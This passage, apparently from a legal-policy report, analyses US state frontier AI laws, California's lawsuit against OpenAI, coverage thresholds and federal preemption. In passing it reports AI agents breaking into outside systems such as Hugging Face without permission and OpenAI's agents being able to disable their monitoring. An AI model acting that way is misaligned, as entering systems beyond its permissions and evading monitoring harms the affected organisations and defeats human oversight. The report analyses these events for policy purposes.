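California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state's lawyers say the company answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

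OpenAI describes its conduct differently. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

Publishing a detailed report on one attack doesn't satisfy a demand for records of all the others. But a company can have good reasons to object to a subpoena, for example if the records include privileged legal advice or technical details that would help an attacker. Without seeing the subpoenas and OpenAI's full answers, the public cannot tell how much of the refusal was reasonable.

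The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the information, because both sides can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes about confidentiality. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

#### The complaint that Bonta singled out OpenAI

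Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models entered outside systems without permission, so it is fair to question the attorney general's priorities. Bonta may still sue other developers. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported in September that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

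Pointing to rivals' accidents is a weak legal defence for OpenAI, because a state can enforce the law against one company even if others have broken it too, just as the police can stop one speeding driver among many. OpenAI could still use those accidents to argue that no developer knows how to contain such capable agents, so a reasonable company might have suffered the same attack. The state would reply that a company without a secure place to test these models should not have tested them, or should have kept their safeguards on.

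Bonta also has a power over OpenAI that he may lack over its rivals, because state attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. OpenAI needed his consent in 2025 to restructure that parent and its business. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says he signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. If OpenAI broke that agreement, he could presumably ask a court to enforce it.

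### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

No California decision seems to treat AI testing as a public nuisance. The closest guidance comes from lawsuits over products that harmed many people.

*People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017) began when ten cities and counties sued companies that had made or sold lead paint, which can damage children's brains. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard from homes. The appeal court upheld their liability because they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. Merely making the paint or failing to warn about it would not have made them liable. The court limited the order to homes built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted indoor lead paint after 1950.

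Bonta's case is stronger than the lead paint case in one respect. The paint companies sold a product that other people put on walls decades before the trial, whereas OpenAI ran the agents itself, on its own computers, and chose which safeguards to remove. If the state proves that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, it should be able to show that the company created the hazard.

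Proving harm to the public will be harder. Lead paint was still in many homes at the time of the trial, whereas the known damage from the Hugging Face attack was mostly to one company, and the agents accessed five customer datasets. The state can point to other victims, but much of its argument concerns what future agents might do. In 1994 a California appeal court rejected a nuisance claim by property owners who feared an explosion at fuel tanks near an Orange County airport. Bonta can cite actual break-ins as well as fears, but he will need to show that the break-ins are part of a continuing danger to many people.

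OpenAI will also say that it has already removed the hazard that an abatement order would address. The company reports that it has strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, but the discovery in October that its agents could disable monitoring weakens this defence.

#### The opioid cases

Courts reached different results when local governments in California sued companies over opioid painkillers. Three counties and the city of Oakland accused four drug manufacturers of causing an epidemic of addiction through misleading marketing. Judge Peter Wilson ruled for the manufacturers in 2021, finding that the local governments had not shown that the marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

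Basing the nuisance claim on OpenAI's public statements would be risky. Even if the company exaggerated its oversight, its agents broke into Hugging Face because of the testing, not because of the exaggeration. The statements belong in the unfair competition claim, where the state only has to show that they were likely to deceive.

San Francisco had more success against the pharmacy chain Walgreens. In 2022, federal judge Charles Breyer found that Walgreens pharmacists had filled many suspicious opioid prescriptions without properly checking them, and that this had substantially contributed to a public nuisance in the city. Walgreens later agreed to pay $230 million. The allegation that OpenAI overlooked weeks of warning signs is similar, although the damage from opioids in San Francisco was far greater.

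The opioid rulings came from trial judges and do not bind the court in Bonta's case, but the lead paint decision is a precedent that trial courts should follow. Together, the decisions suggest that the state has a good argument about OpenAI's conduct and a much less certain one about the scale of the harm.

#### What a court could order

The lead paint companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the first suit. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a judgment that took even three years would concern technology OpenAI no longer used. The state can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but it would have to convince the judge that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm.

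A judge would also have to decide what safe testing requires. An order to keep risk at an "acceptable" level would be as vague as the companies' own frameworks. A better order would require precautions that an inspector could check, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, keeping activity logs where agents cannot alter them, and promptly telling any organisation whose systems an agent enters.

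Such an order would bind OpenAI to safety duties that SB 53 does not impose on any company. It would be a poor substitute for a law, since it would not bind OpenAI's competitors and a judge would have written it for a single set of facts. But it could take effect without a new statute, and legislators could later use it as a model.

### Suits by other states and private groups

An attorney general can sue an AI company without a frontier law. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous advice. Florida, which brought its own case in June 2026, later asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The group of eight also wants to stop the company from developing self-improving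 models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. These requests go well beyond anything in SB 53, but the states may have trouble persuading a judge that harm from a chatbot justifies limits on research.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The caption of their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites only that law. The nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

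The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling gives this argument some support. The court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy. But the association had to show that it spent this time for reasons other than preparing the lawsuit.

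The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its nonprofit co-plaintiffs are asking for much more than Bonta, who wants OpenAI to test its models safely. They want five companies to stop developing new models, which a judge is unlikely to order without very strong evidence. But they have a good reason to seek an injunction instead of waiting to claim compensation. They cite Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

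## Which developers should be covered

Legislators have four main ways to choose which companies a frontier AI law covers: the amount of computing used to train a model, the cost of the training, the company's revenue, and what the finished model can do. California, New York and Illinois all use compute to decide which models count and revenue to decide which developers have the full set of duties.

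### How to estimate training compute

Researchers use a simple rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

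Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the states' threshold. The rule works well for models whose details are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published.

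SB 53 also counts the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If Calder had stopped at 36 trillion tokens, training would have used about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. But if Calder then used reinforcement learning, the model might write 6 trillion tokens of practice answers and learn from all of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so this stage would add about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The total would be roughly 1.06 × 10^26, enough to make the finished model a frontier model.

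### The case for each test

The table compares the thresholds in the main laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Compute | Training cost | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million | None |
| RAISE Act as first passed | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million | None |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | None | More than $500 million for a large developer |
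| EU AI Act, strictest duties | More than 10^25 | None | None |

#### Training compute

Compute is easy to calculate in advance, and it is a fairly good guide to which models are most capable. Matthias Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance.

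Compute was a much poorer guide to capability for models behind the frontier, where better methods greatly reduced the computing needed to reach a given level. Mertens and colleagues found that even a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than fortyfold. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some capable models, and more as methods improve.

This had happened before any of the three states passed its law. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the model came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training that model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the states' threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than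 to train the weaker GPT-4.5.

The same line will also cover many more models as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, compared with the handful that lawyers counted in July 2026. Many of the models over the line will be well behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving line, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They expected about 14 to 16 models a year to exceed it, with little growth over time. But a developer could not be sure where the moving line was unless its rivals disclosed their training compute, which the leading companies often keep secret.

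#### Training cost

A spending test limits the law to developers with a lot of money, whether or not they have customers. The original RAISE Act used one alongside the compute threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum noted that New York's spending test could have covered a different group of companies from California's revenue test. For example, it could have covered a laboratory that spent heavily on training before it had anything to sell.

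When computing gets cheaper, a cost test can stop covering a training run of the same size. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $70 million and fall below a $100 million threshold, although the model would be just as dangerous.

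Costs are also easy to dispute. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A legislature using a cost test would have to specify which experiments counted and how to price chips the developer owned.

#### Company revenue

Revenue indicates which companies can afford lawyers, testers and auditors, though it does not measure how dangerous their models are. It is also easier to check than compute, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

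Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who praised SB 53, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing for regulating the largest developers as whole companies instead of attaching duties to individual models. They reasoned that many of the risks come from what a company does internally and how it manages itself. They suggested deciding whom to cover by a company's spending on AI research and development, which would avoid much of the argument over how to count a model's compute. Regulating whole companies would also be well suited to accidents like those of 2026, since an unsafe test environment is dangerous whichever model is in it.

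The working group behind SB 53 was more doubtful about thresholds based on company size. It thought compute was currently the best cost-related measure, but should usually be combined with others. The states' two-part test broadly follows this advice.

#### Measured capability

A capability test would cover models that can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen. This is the most direct approach, and it would address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues thought thresholds based on risk evaluations were promising but had practical problems.

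If the law covered developers based on their models' abilities, a developer could not test whether it was covered until it had trained at least part of a model. It could also avoid the law by testing badly. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold, which suggests that many test results would be disputed.

Capability would work better as a second test than as the only one. In the EU, for example, the European Commission can also apply the AI Act's strictest duties to a model below the 10^25 line, based partly on its abilities and number of users.

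### Five hard cases

No court appears to have ruled on any of these cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of each statute. "Basic duties" means publishing the short transparency report, reporting incidents and not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

| Case | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model below the line | No safety duties for the model; some whistleblower protection | No duties | No duties |
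| Small model distilled from a frontier model | As above; duties for the larger model remain | Duties only for the larger model | Duties only for the larger model |
| Low-revenue laboratory above the line | Basic duties and whistleblower protections | Basic duties | Basic duties and whistleblower protections |
| Foreign open-weight developer above the line | Basic or full duties, depending on revenue | The same, if the model operates partly in the state | The same, with registration if the model operates partly in the state |
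| Company that modifies another's frontier model | None, unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself | None, unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself | Unclear |

#### A capable model below the line

Developers, even OpenAI and Google, do not have to include smaller models in their safety frameworks or publish transparency reports on them. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving these models. New York's law does not encourage such reports.

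The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, regardless of the compute used to train it. A safety researcher at a frontier developer could therefore report a serious danger from a small model and be protected against retaliation. Illinois's definition covers only frontier models, so the same researcher might have less protection there.

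#### A model distilled from a larger one

In distillation, a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. DeepSeek did this with R1 in 2025, using about 800,000 examples to fine-tune several small models. One with only 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

All three laws count the compute used in a model's original training run and in later modifications. A large model that only supplies training examples for a small one is a separate model, so its training compute probably does not count towards the small model's total. It could count if the developer made the small model by removing some of the large model's weights and training the rest, since that looks like a modification of the large model.

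New York's legislators had anticipated this problem. An early version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--A*, defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped this rule.

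That was a mistake, because Calder could now keep its largest model inside the company and sell only a distilled version that was nearly as capable. It would still have to send the state summaries of any risk assessments of the large model's internal use, but would not have to publish a transparency report on the version the public used.

#### A laboratory with little revenue

A laboratory can raise enough money from investors to train a frontier model without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

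A laboratory that has trained a frontier model has only the basic duties of a frontier developer, unless its revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeds $500 million. With only those duties, it does not have to write a safety framework, register in New York or Illinois, or undergo an audit. This is a serious gap because a research laboratory may use its models mostly inside the company, where the basic transparency report does not apply.

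An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. All of an affiliate's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. For example, DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer have the same founder, so the fund's revenue would count if he controls both. A technology giant that invests billions in a laboratory but does not control it is not an affiliate, though the statutes do not define control.

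The revenue test is also slow to cover fast-growing companies. A laboratory that earned $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would not count as a large developer until 1 January 2029.

#### A foreign developer of open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it in all three states, because anyone can then use, copy or modify it. A foreign company that publishes a frontier model's weights has the same duties as an American one. However, many leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025, including DeepSeek's, were below the threshold for frontier models.

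Even if a foreign model is above the coverage threshold, a state may struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. An American cloud company that only hosts the model for its customers is not its developer, so it has no duties under these laws. The public may therefore know least about some of the models that are easiest to copy. Federal officials have more ways to pressure a foreign developer than a state attorney general does.

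#### A company that modifies another's model

Suppose a hospital software company downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it on medical records. The new model is probably also a frontier model, because the compute used for the original training counts towards its total. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". The company has used only a small amount, so it has no duties in either state.

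Illinois left out those words. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. A court could read this as covering the hospital software company, although legislators probably did not intend to regulate every business that adapts an open model. The Illinois agency should settle this in guidance before the law takes effect.

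The wording in California and New York creates a different problem, because it can leave nobody required to report on a frontier model that two companies trained. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 through reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

SB 1047 would have covered large modifications through its separate threshold for fine-tuning. The EU's 2025 guidelines generally make a company responsible for a modified model if the company's changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A similar rule would work for the states, because it would exempt the hospital software company but not a laboratory that substantially improves someone else's model.

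### New York's exemptions and territorial limit

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A start-up founded by professors is not exempt, and neither is a university in another state.

The university exemption has little effect while training a frontier model costs more than most universities can afford. It could matter more as shared computing clusters grow, which may be why the act also exempts Empire AI. Without such an exemption, a university can face the full duties. Stanford, for example, would count as a large developer in California if it trained a frontier model, because its yearly revenue is far above $500 million.

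Illinois has no academic exemption, but a developer there does not "deploy" a model by sharing it with outsiders primarily for research. California and New York make this exception only when the developer shares the model primarily to develop or evaluate it. New York and Illinois define "person" to include nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory probably falls outside both laws.

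New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState suggested that this limit might help the law survive a legal challenge. The limit excludes very few released models, but it matters more for models used only inside a company. For example, New York's duties would probably not apply to an unreleased prototype that a company built and ran entirely in California.

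SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, as Morrison Foerster noted. Illinois uses similar words to New York's, but only for its registration requirement.

### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's three main definitions by 1 January 2027. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argued that the law's value would depend partly on the state keeping its definition of "frontier" up to date.

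The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also consider comparable thresholds elsewhere, and adopt a federal definition in its recommendations as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability does, because a developer can calculate both in advance. But outsiders often cannot check a developer's compute, because companies keep their parameter and training token counts secret. New York and Illinois will at least publish lists of the large developers that register. California has no such list. It should require developers to tell the state confidentially how much compute they used.

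Little from the review is public so far. The California Department of Technology accepted comments on each of the three definitions until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and said it might publish all the responses. As of August 2026, an official register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report, but the first was not yet due.

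Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Legislators removed that provision, which protects developers from sudden changes but makes it harder for the law to keep up with the technology. New York's office will also recommend updates to its state's law from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029. If the three states adopt different recommendations, they will lose the common threshold that now makes it fairly easy for a developer to comply with all three laws.

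In its first report, the department should recommend keeping the 10^26 threshold but also covering capable models distilled from a frontier model. It should also propose a lower threshold, perhaps the EU's 10^25, above which developers would have to run a short set of common tests for dangerous abilities. If a model did as well as current frontier models on these tests, its developer would have the same duties as frontier developers. This would still miss a model as efficient as DeepSeek's R1, so the state would also need a way to designate exceptional models below the lower threshold.

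## What states may do under federal law

By early December 2026 Congress had not displaced any of the three frontier laws. A developer that wanted to escape one would have to convince a court that Congress has overridden it, that the president or a federal agency has done so, that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily, or that it violates the developer's freedom of speech.

Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, is based in Texas and releases a frontier model to users everywhere. SB 53 requires its transparency report to include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, but Calder refuses to publish that summary. California's attorney general sues for a penalty, and Calder tries each argument in turn.

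### Whether Congress has overridden the state laws

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law can override, or preempt, state law in three ways. Congress can say in a statute that it is overriding state law. It can regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Or a state law can conflict with a federal one, because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety, courts often presume that Congress did not mean to override state law unless it made that clear.

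Calder's first argument fails because no federal statute regulates what frontier developers must publish about catastrophic risk. The federal tests of new models are voluntary, so they neither exclude state regulation of the subject nor forbid publication. Calder might show a narrow conflict if a federal agency had classified some test results, but SB 53 allows redactions to protect national security or comply with federal law.

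Congress could change this by law, within limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Hung (2026) lists this anti-commandeering principle among the constitutional dimensions of federal preemption. A federal law that imposes duties on developers easily satisfies this principle. A bare ban on state AI laws is more open to challenge, although its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right to be free of state rules.

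### Whether the president or an agency can override them

The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, and a president's policy is not a law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a murder case, even though he was trying to carry out an international court's judgment. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court said that the enforcement priorities of federal officers do not displace state law.

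An executive order condemning state AI laws would not excuse Calder from publishing its summary. A federal agency's regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make it, but Congress has given no agency clear power over frontier developers' safety disclosures.

### Whether they burden interstate commerce too heavily

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law.

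The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms that confined breeding pigs in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so the law mainly affected farmers in other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. All nine justices rejected the idea that large effects outside a state make its law almost automatically invalid.

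The justices disagreed about a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The producers lost five to four. Three of the five in the majority thought that judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and four of the five thought that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The test still applies, but it is hard for challengers to win under it.

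Calder would probably do no better. SB 53 treats Texan and Californian developers alike, and several of the companies it covers are based in California, so it is hardly protectionist. Summarising tests it has already run would cost Calder little compared with its $2 billion in revenue. The law's benefit, early warning of a danger to many lives, is easier to defend than the one in *Ross*.

The argument would be stronger for a developer that kept its model out of California. The majority in *Ross* distinguished an older case in which Illinois had directly regulated transactions between people with no connection to the state. New York's territorial limit avoids this problem, and California should add a similar one to SB 53.

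### Whether forced disclosures violate free speech

Calder's best argument is based on the First Amendment, which protects companies from some laws that make them speak. The outcome depends largely on how strict a standard the court applies.

The easier standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Zauderer was a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, and Ohio could require him to mention that they might still owe court costs.

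*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* standard. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including those run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court ruled that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. But the majority said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

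The least favorable precedent for SB 53 is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. The court held that these reports forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and ruled that the reporting provisions probably failed that test. California settled the case in 2025 and gave up enforcing those provisions.

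The release date, the supported languages and the extent to which outside evaluators took part are plainly factual parts of Calder's report, so they fit *Zauderer*. The result of a particular test probably fits too, since it describes Calder's own product. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the same appeals court let a city require phone shops to tell customers about federal radiation guidelines, despite the industry's objection that the notice was misleading.

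The assessment of catastrophic risk is harder to classify. Calder would say that any estimate of the chance that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths is a prediction, that experts disagree fiercely about such predictions, and that California is making it take part in that dispute. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the appeals court ruled against a requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material, partly because it made them give opinions.

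California has a good reply, which is that it does not tell developers what to conclude. A developer that sincerely and reasonably thinks the risk is tiny may say so. Whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen is also a question about what a product does, unlike the definition of hate speech, which concerns the opinions a platform should allow. The factual parts of the report should therefore be upheld, and the risk summary probably should be too. But a judge who followed *X Corp.* closely could strike down the summary and leave the rest of SB 53 in force.

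### Federal pressure on the states

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them through Congress. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI, a legal research institute, later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate vote gave the states no lasting legal protection, since a later Congress could still pass a moratorium.

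President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules, but the order gives it no new legal grounds.

The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left in a programme called BEAD after states have paid for new networks. Congress may attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But Congress had written that condition into a statute, and drinking by young drivers obviously affects road safety. A state that lost broadband money could argue that Congress never authorised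 a condition about AI, and that AI safety has little to do with laying cables.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He was right about the law, but federal pressure can stop a state from legislating even if no case goes to court.

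#### Utah's HB 286

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, proposed HB 286, a frontier AI bill much like SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, put most duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and required incident reports within 15 days. It also required child protection plans for large chatbots that minors were likely to use.

The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

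The letter did not legally bind Utah's legislators. It may have influenced them because it came from their own party's president, but the bill could have failed for other reasons. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

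#### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department went to court over it. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

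The federal government thus got a weaker law without having to prove its case. Other states got no ruling on its arguments, and a legislature that wants to avoid a lawsuit may well follow Colorado's example.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would declare a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

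The FTC's statement would be weak evidence in court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels overrode certain state lawsuits. The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws badly. Executive Order 14365 asked the FTC to consider state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers, but SB 53 does not specify what answers developers' models should give.

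Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account of the year's federal actions lists no suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The first duties under the New York and Illinois laws begin in January 2027, which will give developers there a more immediate reason to sue. The leading developers have less reason than most, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law.

### The three-year freeze in the June draft

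On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Jung (2026) argued that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The draft was an attempt at such a compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted federal safety duties, and Trahan accepted preemption.

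A bipartisan federal draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let them regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would instead have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents under federal law.

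Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, and listed them separately from the laws it would preempt (Office of Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). But Roll Call found no such distinction in the bill. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise concluded that the bill's wording could preempt all three. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal duties, but state legislatures could not have added to them.

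The House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would probably have suspended Illinois's audits before the first one took place. In exchange, it offered a stronger audit. Federally licensed bodies would have checked large developers every six months, judging both whether their safety plans were good enough and whether they had followed them.

That federal audit would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. If the draft had become law on 1 March 2027, both the freeze and the federal audit would have ended on 1 March 2030. Illinois could then have started its own audits, more than two years later than planned.

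The freeze drew criticism from an advocacy group and from federal and state lawmakers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned in a letter that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state measures in court. LawAI thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

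### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the draft, partly to reduce its effect on state law.

Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. Section 9(c) preserves the states' power over four other matters:

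- laws of general application that do not target AI developers;
- how businesses and individuals use AI systems, as long as the state puts no duties on developers over training, testing or release;
- the protection of minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- state governments' own purchases and use of AI.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations adopted after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 unaffected, or obligations that go beyond federal law, which might let a state keep any duty that matched the federal one. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published in July, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. A court would probably apply the clause to all three, but Congress should make the meaning clear in the text.

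#### What the states would lose and keep

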